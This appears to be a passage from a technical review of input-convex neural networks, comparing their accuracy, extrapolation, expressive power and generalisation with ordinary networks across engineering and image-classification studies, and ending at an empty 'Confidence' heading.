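Recent work in engineering compares convex and unrestricted networks on functions that are convex only approximately or only in theory. Liu and colleagues first trained small networks to check whether each unknown function looked roughly convex or concave. They then trained pairs of equal-sized networks to stand in for these functions inside larger optimisation problems. The validation examples came from the same data as the training examples, so these comparisons don't test extrapolation.

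The convex networks were usually less accurate than ordinary ones. One task was to predict how palatable a basket of food aid would be from the amounts of 25 commodities. The convex network had the higher error at four of the six network sizes tested, and the best convex network's error was 25% higher than the best ordinary network's. For wine quality, the errors were close, at 0.445 and 0.434. For the pressure in an oil pipe, the convex network's error was about nine times the ordinary network's.

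Liu and colleagues still recommend convex networks for such problems because they make the larger optimisation problem much easier to solve. When the networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, their algorithm solved the food-aid problem in less than 0.1 seconds using the convex network, while two standard solvers using the ordinary network failed to finish within an hour.

Convexity has a stronger theoretical basis in the modelling of elastic materials. A material such as rubber stores energy as it deforms, and the stress is the derivative of this energy with respect to the deformation. Requiring the energy to be convex in the deformation alone is too strict because it conflicts with basic physical conditions and could rule out buckling. Engineers often require polyconvexity instead, meaning that the energy is a convex function of the deformation together with the associated changes in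 area and volume. This guarantees a form of material stability that computer simulations rely on.

Klein, Kalina and colleagues (2026), in *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization*, compared polyconvex models with similar ones that were not guaranteed to be polyconvex. One dataset described a soft material with a stiff sphere inside, with 800 training examples and about 3,000 test examples that covered a wide range of deformations. The polyconvex model's squared test error was 10 times its counterpart's with one way of describing the deformation to the network and 26 times with the other.

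All four models had test errors no more than about 1.4 times their training errors. There was little overfitting for the constraint to prevent, so it mainly made the models fit worse. Klein and colleagues had removed the few data points that violated material stability, but stability is a weaker condition than polyconvexity, so the true energy may not have been polyconvex. One of the models without the guarantee was also a convex network, but in different inputs, so the comparison isn't purely between convex and unrestricted networks.

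Real materials can also break the assumption. Yang, Padmanabha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity*, modelled six 3D-printed blends of a soft and a stiff resin with two kinds of convex network. In the stiffest blend, the stress first rose in a small bump, and then the material became less stiff. Neither network reproduced this, and Yang and colleagues note that such softening is often hard to capture with convex energy functions.

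### Accuracy outside the training range

Convexity limits how low a network's output can be for inputs beyond the data, because a convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines. Suppose a convex network has learned x² correctly between −2 and 2. At x = 2 its value is 4 and its slope is 4, so its output at x = 4 must be at least 4 + 4 × 2 = 12. The true value is 16. Convexity sets no upper limit there, so the network could still output 1,000, but an unrestricted network could also output a negative number.

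In an illustration from *Odd-DC*, Huang, Grinspun and Chang (2025) trained a convex and an ordinary network on the function x² + y², using points within 2 units of the origin. Outside that disc, the convex network continued smoothly upward while the ordinary one behaved erratically.

Their main application was the simulation of soft objects in computer graphics. A detailed 3D model may have thousands of moving points, so a network learns to compute all their displacements from a few numbers q. Opposite forces often produce roughly opposite displacements, which a convex function can't express unless it is linear. Huang and colleagues therefore use the difference of two convex functions,

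f(q) = φ(q) − φ(−q),

where φ is a convex network. Reversing the sign of q then always reverses the sign of the output.

Each model was trained on one deformation of an object and tested on that deformation, on a larger stretch and on compression, with more than 50 test cases in all. The table gives the average percentage difference from the correct shape. The linear model usually needed more numbers in q to match the networks' accuracy.

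| Test | Ordinary network | Difference of convex functions | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training deformation | 1.67% | 1.69% | 1.75% |
| Larger stretching | 4.80% | 3.26% | 3.31% |
| Unseen compression | 22.38% | 14.07% | 13.51% |

The constraint made almost no difference on the training deformation but reduced the error by 32% for larger stretching and by 37% for compression. There was a cost within the training range when all the models used equally many numbers in q. The ordinary network then reconstructed eight of nine objects more accurately, with errors two to five times lower. (The figures for two of these objects are identical, which may be a mistake.)

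Convexity may not explain the gains in extrapolation. Huang and colleagues argue that convexity discourages oscillation everywhere, but the difference of two convex functions can oscillate. For example, φ(q) = ½(sin q + q²) is convex, because its second derivative, 1 − ½ sin q, is never below ½, yet φ(q) − φ(−q) = sin q. The design guarantees only the symmetry, which probably accounts for much of the improvement under compression. For larger stretching, training may have favoured smoother functions even though the class contains oscillating ones. The linear model did about as well on both tests, which suggests that simple, regular behaviour matters more here than convexity.

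In Klein and colleagues' other dataset, polyconvexity made the models more stable under new conditions but less accurate. They trained the models on 276 examples of a lattice of thin beams under either simple loading along one direction or shear, and tested them on a combination of shear and tension. The polyconvex models' squared errors were 2.7 and 2.0 times those of their counterparts without the constraint. But the counterparts became unstable over much of the range, which would prevent a simulation from converging, so their lower error would be of little use to an engineer simulating the lattice. For the material with the sphere, which had more data, the same kinds of model were stable at every point tested, even without polyconvexity.

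## What can a convex network not represent?

If the true function is not convex, a convex network has an approximation error that more data can't remove. For classifiers, the limitation depends mainly on the number of outputs. Using a single convex output rules out many simple classifiers, but a large enough network with one convex output per class can represent any classifier that an ordinary ReLU network can.

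### Decision regions of a single output

Suppose a network with one convex output f labels an input positive when f(x) is at most some threshold. The positive region is then a convex set, for the same reason that it was an interval in the earlier one-input example. If the network uses ReLU activations, the region also has flat sides. *Deephull Fast Convex Hull Approximation in High Dimensions* proves a version of this and uses it to approximate the convex hull of a dataset.

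Putting a sigmoid on the output doesn't help, as Sivaprasad and colleagues note. The sigmoid is increasing, so its output is at most ½ exactly where f is at most zero, and the decision region doesn't change. Park and Kim also design networks for quasiconvex functions, which need only have a convex region below every threshold. This class is much larger but adds essentially no new decision regions, because the distance function used above to fit random labels on a circle already works for any closed convex region.

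The restriction treats the two classes differently, as in the earlier example of a cluster inside a ring. Suppose one class lies near −2 and 2 on the number line and the other lies near 0. The function |x| − 1 is negative near 0 and positive near −2 and 2, so it separates the classes correctly if the middle class is the positive one, for which f should be at most zero. If we swap the labels, f has to be at most zero near −2 and 2 but above zero between them, which is impossible for a convex function. An ordinary network could reverse the sign of its output, but the negative of a convex function is convex only if the function is linear.

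The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is a standard example of two classes that no straight line can separate. In its smallest version, one class consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other of (0, 1) and (1, 0). A convex function can separate these, since |x₁ − x₂| is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. But if each class fills a pair of opposite quadrants, no convex function can separate them, whichever class gets the lower values. The points (3, 1) and (−1, −3) each have two coordinates of the same sign, but their midpoint, (1, −1), does not. The points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) each have coordinates of opposite signs, but their midpoint is (1, 1).

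In spam filtering, only the spam label needs protection, because senders try to disguise spam as legitimate email but nobody tries to disguise legitimate email as spam. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore put spam on the side where f is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so moving the input by a distance r lowers f by at most r times the length of its slope vector at the original input. If f(x) = 2 and the slope vector there has length 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can remove the spam label.

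### Approximating convex functions

*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018) proves that a large enough convex network can approximate any Lipschitz convex function on a closed and bounded region. The proof first approximates the function by the maximum of many linear functions, such as its tangent planes. It then builds a ReLU network that computes this maximum exactly, using the pattern of skip connections described above. Pfrommer and colleagues extend the result from functions to classifiers.

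For example, between 0 and 1, the maximum of the tangent lines to x² at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is never more than 0.01 below the curve. With 50 evenly spaced tangents, the largest error is 0.0001. The largest error in the slope shrinks more slowly, from 0.2 with five tangents to 0.02 with 50.

Park and Kim prove the general version for functions whose slopes don't change too abruptly. With d inputs and m linear functions, the error in the value is of order m^(−2/d) and the error in the slope is of order m^(−1/d). No choice of m linear functions can achieve a better rate for the slope. They also show that the results hold for ELU with α = 1, because (1/τ)ELU(τu) approaches max{0, u} as τ grows.

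Their networks have skip connections, which IOC-NNs were designed to avoid. On a bounded region, extra units can replace these connections by carrying linear functions from layer to layer, with biases that keep their inputs positive, as in the earlier example max{0, x + 10} − 10. This also works with ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged too.

However, the first layer must be allowed negative weights. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that if every weight is non-negative, including those on the inputs, a ReLU network of any size can't approximate max{x₁, x₂}, even though this function is convex and never decreases when an input increases.

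An inequality from Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, gives a short proof. Gammer states it for networks with non-positive weights on the inputs, but it also holds for non-negative ones. At the corners of the unit square, it requires

F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) ≥ F(1, 0) + F(0, 1).

A ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative cannot represent max{x₁, x₂}. Every function f that it can represent satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) ≥ f(1,0) + f(0,1), but for max{x₁, x₂} the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Closing this gap means changing the four values by at least ¼ on average, so the network must be wrong by at least ¼ at one of these points. Gammer avoids the problem by replacing ReLU with units that take the larger of two values. Chen and colleagues also require all weights to be non-negative, because they chain networks together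 over time, but they avoid the problem by giving the network both x and −x as inputs.

### How many units does it take?

Liu, Hu and Peng (2026), in *SOC-ICNN*, show that every convex ReLU network computes the maximum of a finite number of linear functions. It can therefore approximate a curve only with flat pieces. They also prove a lower bound on the number of pieces. If the true function curves upward by at least μ in every direction, an approximation within ε needs at least

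V(μ/ε)^(d/2) / (2^d ω)

pieces, where V is the volume of the region and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For x² between 0 and 1, μ is 2 and the bound at ε = 0.0001 is 35.4. The true minimum is 36, which is fewer than the 50 tangents above because the best lines cross the curve instead of touching it.

The bound grows quickly with the number of inputs. Approximating ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x₁₀² within 0.01, with each input between 0 and 1, takes at least 120 million pieces. Storing each piece separately would take over a billion parameters. Liu, Hu and Peng conclude that convex ReLU networks use their parameters very inefficiently.

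But a network doesn't have to store each piece separately, as the earlier example with 20 hidden units and more than a million pieces showed. It can approximate each xᵢ² within 0.001 using 12 pieces, which takes 11 ReLU units and a skip connection. The sum of the ten approximations is within 0.01 of ‖x‖². The network needs only one layer of 110 hidden units and about 1,300 parameters, but its output has 12¹⁰ pieces, or about 62 billion, because every combination of one piece per input produces a separate piece of the sum.

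This is why a convex network can need far fewer parameters than a maximum of linear functions. As explained above, the maximum of K linear functions needs only about K units. In the other direction, Chen and colleagues state that representing a network with K units can take about 2^K linear functions. Gammer corrects this second figure. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches on at a hyperplane, and N hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

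C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N hyperplanes. With two inputs and 20 units, this gives 211 pieces instead of about a million. The sum equals 2^N only when there are at least as many inputs as units. For a fixed number of inputs, it grows in proportion to N^d.

The saving in these examples comes from adding units together and doesn't require depth. With only one input, extra depth hardly helps a convex ReLU network. Each hidden unit applies ReLU to a convex function, which can cross zero at most twice, so each unit adds at most two points where the slope changes. Approximating x² within 0.0001 requires 35 such points and so at least 18 units, however many layers they occupy. For an error of ε, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε. An ordinary network can apply ReLU to a zigzag that crosses zero many times,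 so the number of linear pieces can double with each layer.

Hundrieser, Kong and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Hyper Input Convex Neural Networks for Shape Constrained Learning and Optimal Transport*, make better use of depth by combining convex networks with maxout units, which take the maximum of several weighted sums. They prove that the new network needs exponentially fewer parameters than a standard convex network to approximate quadratic functions. This is probably because two convex functions can cross any number of times, so a single maximum can add many changes of slope. In their synthetic tests, the new networks predicted convex functions more accurately than both standard convex networks and ordinary networks.

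Liu, Hu and Peng instead add curved, convex terms to a convex ReLU network. The terms in their SOC-ICNN have the form (α/2)‖Bx + e‖² or λ‖Ax + d‖, with α and λ non-negative. One quadratic term represents ‖x‖² exactly, and one norm term gives a perfectly round decision region, which a ReLU network can only approximate with a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart. IOC-NNs use ELU, which is curved for negative inputs, so the lower bound on the number of flat pieces doesn't apply to them.

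A convex network can need many more layers than an ordinary one to compute the same function. Bakaev and colleagues prove that a convex ReLU network needs n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. An ordinary ReLU network needs only two, according to a 2026 result that they cite. They also prove that for every k, there is a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary network can compute with two hidden layers but a convex network can't compute with k hidden layers. These results concern exact computation, so a good approximation might need fewer layers.

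### Several outputs

When a network has one convex output per class, its prediction depends only on the differences between outputs. As the earlier example of sin q showed, a difference of two convex functions need not be convex. The outputs (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², for example, can represent the version of XOR that fills the quadrants. Both are convex, and their difference is 4x₁x₂, which is positive exactly when the coordinates have the same sign. If the labels are swapped, swapping the outputs is enough to represent the new labelling.

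Sivaprasad and colleagues demonstrated this on a two-class problem in the plane. With one output, their convex network learned a convex region that didn't match the data, but with two outputs it learned a non-convex boundary that did. A short derivation gives a much more general result.

Let g₁, …, g_K be the class scores of any classifier on a bounded region, and suppose their second derivatives are bounded. Add the same term, (λ/2)‖x‖², to every score. This raises the second derivative by λ in every direction, so all the new scores are convex if λ is large enough. The predicted class stays the same because every score rises by the same amount. The softmax probabilities don't change either. Writing t for the added term,

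e^(gₖ + t) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ + t) = e^(gₖ) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ),

because the factor eᵗ cancels.

For example, let the scores be cos(3x) and 0. Adding 4.5x² to both gives cos(3x) + 4.5x² and 4.5x². The second derivative of the first is 9 − 9cos(3x), which is never negative, so both are convex. The prediction still alternates with the sign of cos(3x).

| x | cos(3x) + 4.5x² | 4.5x² | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
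| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| π/3 | 3.93 | 4.93 | 2 |
| 2π/3 | 20.74 | 19.74 | 1 |
| π | 43.41 | 44.41 | 2 |

Park and Kim make a function convex by adding a quadratic term, approximate the result with a convex network and then subtract the term. A classifier with several outputs doesn't need the subtraction, because adding the same term to every score doesn't change which score is highest. If a convex network approximates every new score within δ, it predicts the same class as the original classifier wherever the highest score leads by more than 2δ.

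A convex ReLU network with skip connections can exactly match an ordinary ReLU classifier. The ordinary network's scores are piecewise linear, and Bakaev and colleagues cite a theorem that every such function is a weighted sum of maxima of linear functions. Grouping the positive and negative weights separately writes each score gₖ as a difference of convex functions, pₖ − qₖ. Adding q₁ + … + q_K to every score turns score k into pₖ plus all the q's except qₖ. This sum is convex and piecewise linear, so the convex network can represent it exactly. Because every score shifts by the same amount, the predictions and probabilities are the same as the original network's on every input.

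With enough units, therefore, a convex network with one output per class can represent every classifier that an ordinary ReLU network can. The large reductions in metric entropy described above apply to single convex functions and don't carry over to comparisons between several of them. A large enough convex network could even fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so Sivaprasad and colleagues' network must have failed to do so because of its size or its training.

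Convexity may still rule out many classifiers for a network of fixed size, because the term added to every score can be hard to represent. If the score in the example were cos(30x), the term would have to be at least 450x². This reaches 4,441 at x = π, while the original scores differ by at most 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, (λ/2)‖x‖² can be as large as 1,536λ. In a ReLU network, wherever the slope of one score decreases, the slope of the added term must increase by at least as much. The outputs can share the hidden units that compute this term, but a classifier with a complicated boundary may need many of them.

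### The cost of using one convex function

Some applications need a single convex function, so comparing outputs can't recover the lost capacity. One is image reconstruction, where y is a blurred, noisy or incomplete measurement of an unknown image x. A common method looks for the image that minimises

D(Hx, y) + αR(x).

Here H describes the measuring process and D measures the mismatch with the data. R is a regulariser, a function that should be low for realistic images and high for others. If D and R are both convex, any local minimum is a global one.

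Convexity limits how R can penalise sharp edges. Suppose R assigns a penalty ψ(t) to a difference of t between neighbouring pixels, with ψ(0) = 0. If ψ is convex, ψ(10t) is at least 10ψ(t), so an edge ten times as sharp gets at least ten times the penalty. A non-convex penalty can level off, so it can remove small differences caused by noise without heavily penalising real edges.

*Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* compares ten designs for the regulariser R, two of which are convex. The convex designs have about 15,000 and 26,000 parameters, while the non-convex ones have between 15,000 and 4 million, so ranking them would not separate the effect of convexity from that of size. Adding layers to the convex networks wouldn't easily close the gap, because those with more than two layers were difficult to train and did not perform significantly better.

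The fairest comparison is between two regularisers with about 15,000 parameters each, both of which apply a penalty to the outputs of learned filters. The first penalty is convex, while the second may curve downward by a limited amount. When the task is only denoising, the data term curves upward enough to compensate, so the objective remains convex even though the second regulariser is not. This is the same idea as adding a quadratic term to the class scores.

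Chen and colleagues used a simulation of a 12-storey office building to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is restricted to convex functions. They trained a convex and an ordinary recurrent network on ten months of data to predict energy use, and tested them on the next two months. The convex network's typical error was 0.054, about 6% higher than the ordinary network's 0.051. A linear model had an error of 0.240.

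They then used each model to choose temperature settings that would minimise energy use. The convex network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, but its settings reduced consumption by 23%, compared with 12% for the ordinary network and 4% for the linear model. Finding the best settings is a convex problem with the convex network, while the search through the ordinary network's inputs could stop at a poor solution.

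In optimal transport, enforcing convexity can worsen the results even though the ideal solution comes from a convex function. *Implicit Neural Optimal Transport via Fixed-Point Optimization* (2026) compares networks with and without enforced convexity. The convex versions converged fastest and most steadily but gave worse solutions, and the non-convex versions did best overall. Large enough convex networks can approximate any convex function, so the worse solutions probably come from limited network size or from training. The paper likewise attributes them to a restricted parameter space and a bias in the optimisation.

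### Ways to recover capacity

One remedy is to require convexity only in the inputs where it is useful. The partially convex networks of Amos and colleagues are convex in some inputs, x, for every fixed value of the others, u, but can depend on u in any way. For example, if x is a thermostat setting and u is the time of day, gradient descent can still find the best setting, while energy use can rise and fall over the day. This doesn't help much with image classification, where there is no obvious reason to treat some pixels differently from others.

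Another remedy is to transform the input before it reaches the convex network. Pfrommer and colleagues use the features x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is the average colour in the dataset and the absolute value acts on each entry separately. The network is convex in these features, but it can decrease as |x − μ| increases, so it need not be convex in x. With μ = 0, for example, it can represent 1 − |x|, which solves the problem with the swapped labels above. It can also solve XOR on whole quadrants, using

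|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁| − |x₂|.

This function is convex in the four features x₁, x₂, |x₁| and |x₂|. It is zero when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

*Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) uses a bijective feature map, meaning that each input corresponds to exactly one point in the feature space and vice versa. If the map and its inverse are continuous, the network can bend a convex decision region into another shape but can't split it into separate pieces. A single output therefore can't represent a class made of two separate clusters. The absolute-value features avoid this limit because they fold the input space, so one convex region can cover several separate parts of it.

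Some networks, such as *CDiNN* (2021), subtract one convex network from another. These differences can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. An IOC-NN with two outputs, f₁ and f₂, already classifies by such a difference, because comparing the outputs gives the same decision as taking the sign of f₁ − f₂.

In the comparison of regularisers, using the difference of two convex networks raises the number of parameters from about 26,000 to 53,000. It also removes the guarantee that every local minimum is global. One can still reduce the objective in steps, each time replacing the subtracted network with its tangent plane at the current image. This gives a convex function that is never below the true objective, so minimising it can't increase the true objective. But the steps may stop at an image that isn't a global minimum.

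Sivaprasad and colleagues also combine several convex networks in a mixture of experts, with a separate gating network to weight them. In their example, one class forms a V shape, which a single convex region can't match. The gating network divides the plane into five parts, each with its own convex network, and two of these handle the arms of the V. Training alternates between improving the experts and improving the gating network.

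They also describe a version that trains the experts one after another, giving more weight to examples the previous expert got wrong, then freezes the experts and trains the gating network. In both versions the gating network can be non-convex. With enough experts, the gating network could send each training example to one that gives the desired label, so the mixture could memorise noise even if no single expert could.

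## Do convex networks generalise better on image classification?

Theory doesn't settle whether convexity helps networks of practical size, so the answer has to come from experiments. The main ones are by Sivaprasad and colleagues. Their convex networks had a smaller generalisation gap than ordinary ones in all ten comparisons. Test accuracy clearly rose in only three, all with fully connected networks, and fell in all four comparisons of convolutional networks.

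### How the networks differed

Sivaprasad and colleagues used six image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, on each dataset. The MLP had three hidden layers of 800 units each, and they used accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training.

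They also tested two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AllConv consists almost entirely of convolutions. In DenseNet, each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the block's earlier layers.

The convex versions differed from the ordinary ones in more than the signs of their weights. Besides the ELU activations and extra first-layer units already mentioned, they had whitened inputs (pixel values with an average of zero and no correlation with one another) and a learning rate that fell more slowly during training. Sivaprasad and colleagues say these changes don't affect the performance of ordinary networks, but they give no figures. Some of the differences below could therefore come from these changes and not from convexity.

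The source of the convolutional baselines is also slightly unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, Sivaprasad and colleagues say they compared their convex networks with results from the original AllConv and DenseNet papers, but the conference version omits this statement.

### Accuracy

The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Dataset | Training, ordinary | Training, convex | Test, ordinary | Test, convex |
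|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 99.34 | 98.77 | 99.16 | 99.25 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 94.80 | 90.41 | 90.61 | 90.58 |
| MLP | STL-10 | 81.00 | 62.30 | 52.32 | 54.55 |
| MLP | SVHN | 91.76 | 81.18 | 86.19 | 86.37 |
| MLP | CIFAR-10 | 97.99 | 73.27 | 63.83 | 69.89 |
| MLP | CIFAR-100 | 84.60 | 46.90 | 32.68 | 41.08 |
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 99.31 | 93.20 | 92.80 | 90.60 |
| AllConv | CIFAR-100 | 97.87 | 67.07 | 69.50 | 65.08 |
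| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.46 | 94.22 | 94.06 | 91.12 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 98.42 | 74.90 | 75.36 | 68.53 |

For MLPs, convexity raised test accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, 8.4 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on STL-10. On the other three datasets, it changed test accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Making the convolutional networks convex lowered their test accuracy by 2.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Sivaprasad and colleagues call these accuracies comparable, but on CIFAR-10 the convex DenseNet made about 50% more mistakes than the ordinary one, misclassifying 8.9% of test images rather than 5.9%.

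In an appendix, Sivaprasad and colleagues report test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs for each architecture. It rose from 63.83% to 69.89% for the MLP, but fell from 92.21% to 90.34% for AllConv and from 93.86% to 90.43% for DenseNet. The confidence intervals are at most ±0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three differences. Sivaprasad and colleagues report no repeated runs for the other five datasets.

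### Where the narrower gap comes from

The next table shows how much of the narrowing of each gap came from lower training accuracy and how much from higher test accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means test accuracy fell, which by itself widens the gap.

| Network | Dataset | Gap, ordinary | Gap, convex | Narrowing from lower training accuracy | Narrowing from higher test accuracy |
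|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 0.18 | −0.48 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 4.19 | −0.17 | 4.39 | −0.03 |
| MLP | STL-10 | 28.68 | 7.75 | 18.70 | 2.23 |
| MLP | SVHN | 5.57 | −5.19 | 10.58 | 0.18 |
| MLP | CIFAR-10 | 34.16 | 3.38 | 24.72 | 6.06 |
| MLP | CIFAR-100 | 51.92 | 5.82 | 37.70 | 8.40 |
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 6.51 | 2.60 | 6.11 | −2.20 |
| AllConv | CIFAR-100 | 28.37 | 1.99 | 30.80 | −4.42 |
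| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 5.40 | 3.10 | 5.24 | −2.94 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 23.06 | 6.37 | 23.52 | −6.83 |

These gaps are recalculated from the accuracies because some of the printed gaps don't match them. For Fashion-MNIST, for example, the paper prints 3.81 and −0.02 instead of 4.19 and −0.17. It also gives two training accuracies for the ordinary MLP on CIFAR-10, 97.99% and 99.17%. None of these discrepancies changes which network has the smaller gap.

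Lower training accuracy accounts for at least 80% of the narrowing of the gap between training and test accuracy in every case. For the MLPs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose, which suggests that much of what the ordinary network had learned was memorisation that harmed it on new images. For the convolutional networks, test accuracy fell as well. The convex DenseNet lost 5.2 points on the CIFAR-10 training images and 2.9 on the test images, so it must also have missed patterns that hold for new images.

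Sivaprasad and colleagues observe that convexity helped MLPs most where the ordinary network had the largest generalisation gap. The pattern doesn't extend to convolutional networks. Convexity raised the MLP's test accuracy on STL-10 by 2.2 points but lowered AllConv's on CIFAR-100 by 4.4, although both ordinary networks had gaps of about 28 points. A large gap therefore doesn't show that a convex network would do better.

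One possible reason for the difference is that convolution already restricts the network in a way that suits images, by applying the same filter at every position. An MLP has no such restriction, so it has more to gain from convexity. But convolution helps far more than convexity does. On CIFAR-10, the convex MLP's test accuracy was still 23 points below the ordinary AllConv's.

### Test accuracy above training accuracy

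On SVHN, the convex MLP was 5.2 points more accurate on the test images than on the training images. Preventing overfitting can't explain a gap this large in favour of the test set, although Sivaprasad and colleagues present such gaps as a sign of exceptional generalisation. A classifier fixed in advance has the same expected accuracy on both sets if they come from the same source. Training normally raises accuracy on the training set relative to the test set, so without any overfitting the gap should be about zero.

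Chance can't explain it either, since SVHN has about 26,000 test images and the sampling error in test accuracy is only about 0.2 points. The test images may be easier, or the two accuracies may have been measured under different conditions. Training accuracy is often an average over a whole pass through the data, during which the network is still improving, or it may include randomly distorted images.

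### Random labels

To test resistance to noise, Sivaprasad and colleagues randomised the labels of 20% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, left the test labels correct, and trained both versions of AllConv. Training ended when the loss fell below 0.001 or after 2,000 passes through the data. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, and the training and test accuracies at the end.

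| Random labels | Best test, ordinary | Best test, convex | Final test, ordinary | Final test, convex | Final training, ordinary | Final training, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.72 | 85.85 | 76.31 | 83.61 | 98.73 | 70.22 |
| 40% | 80.47 | 81.58 | 61.83 | 81.01 | 97.96 | 54.63 |
| 60% | 75.80 | 75.91 | 46.71 | 71.75 | 97.80 | 39.31 |
| 80% | 60.24 | 61.48 | 27.75 | 56.20 | 97.83 | 23.80 |
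| 100% | 10.53 | 10.62 | 10.10 | 9.94 | 97.80 | 10.21 |

With 80% random labels, the convex network's final test accuracy was twice that of the ordinary network, which had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. But the ordinary network had reached 60.24% test accuracy earlier in training, 1.24 points below the convex network's best, so early stopping would have recovered most of the benefit. The ordinary network's best accuracy was higher than the convex network's final accuracy at 20%, 60% and 80% noise, and only half a point lower at 40%.

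The convex network also did better with early stopping. At 80% noise, its test accuracy fell 5.3 points from its peak by the end of training, so convexity reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it.

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the convex network is better even at the best stopping point. Its advantage there is between 0.1 and 1.2 points, and they report no repeated runs. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone could produce differences of about a point.

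The best stopping points may also have been chosen using the test data. With entirely random labels, no network should beat 10% on average, yet both best accuracies are above 10.5%, as one would expect from picking the highest of many measurements. Choosing them this way would make the best accuracies slightly too high for both networks. In practice, the stopping point would have to be chosen using validation data.

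### Why the gaps are negative under label noise

At 80% noise, the convex network's final gap was 23.80 − 56.20 = −32.40 points. This happens because the training labels are noisy and the test labels are clean. Suppose that a fraction p of the training labels are random, with all ten classes equally likely, and that a classifier with true accuracy a has memorised none of them. Its expected training accuracy is

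(1 − p)a + p/10.

When p is 0.8, even a perfect classifier would match only 28% of the training labels, while its test accuracy would be 100%, a gap of −72 points. The ordinary network also had a negative gap at its best point, with 22.40% training accuracy and 60.24% test accuracy. Negative gaps in this experiment are therefore not unique to convex networks.

The formula gives a better measure of memorisation. At 80% noise, a classifier with the convex network's final test accuracy would score 19.2% on the training labels if it had memorised nothing. The convex network scored 23.8%, an excess of 4.6 points. The ordinary network's excess was 84 points, so the convex network memorised far less.

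The formula also shows that early stopping doesn't require clean validation labels. As long as p is below 1, accuracy on the noisy labels rises with true accuracy, so the best stopping point is the same for both, apart from sampling error.

### What the random-label results leave open

Sivaprasad and colleagues report that a convex MLP, like the convex AllConv, did no better than guessing on its training images when all the labels were random. Convexity alone probably doesn't explain the MLP's failure, because a convex MLP of this size can represent any linear classifier of the pixels, and linear classifiers can fit some random labels.

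By a rough calculation, a linear classifier fitted by least squares to 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each would give the assigned label the highest score for about 28% of the training images, even if the labels were random. This is because each image's own label has a weight of about 6% in its predicted scores. The convex MLP reached only 10%, which suggests that the low figure is due to how it was trained.

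How much the ordinary network collapses may also depend on which network is used. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They added 1,400 pictures of automobiles, each randomly labelled cat or dog, so 20% of the training labels were random. They measured accuracy on new images of cats and dogs.

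Smaller and shallower networks got worse late in training, as AllConv did, but larger, deeper convolutional networks hardly got worse, even after fitting every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same pattern when they gave random labels to cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

By comparison, the ordinary AllConv's final accuracy at 20% noise was 9.4 points below its best. A larger ordinary network might lose much less accuracy, which would shrink the convex network's advantage at the end of training. However, the advantage was greatest at 80% noise, far above the level in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment.

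### Duplicate images

About 3.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images are near-copies of training images, so a network can get them right by memorising. The ciFAIR-10 dataset replaces them with new images. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that the convex networks lost less accuracy than the non-convex ones when tested on ciFAIR-10 instead of CIFAR-10.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ciFAIR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, convex | ciFAIR-10, convex |
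|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.60 | 63.08 | 69.89 | 69.51 |
| AllConv | 92.80 | 91.14 | 90.60 | 90.47 |
| DenseNet | 94.06 | 93.28 | 91.12 | 90.73 |

The ordinary AllConv lost 1.66 points according to these figures, but the paper reports the drop as 0.66, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

The smaller drops are weak evidence that convex networks memorise less. Suppose the ordinary DenseNet got every duplicate right and was 94% accurate on the replacements. Its overall accuracy would fall by 3.25 × 0.06, or about 0.2 points, but it actually fell by 0.78. The rest would have to come from harder replacement images or differences between training runs, and either could also affect the comparison with the convex version. Both ordinary convolutional networks remained more accurate than the convex ones on the new test set.

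### Confidence

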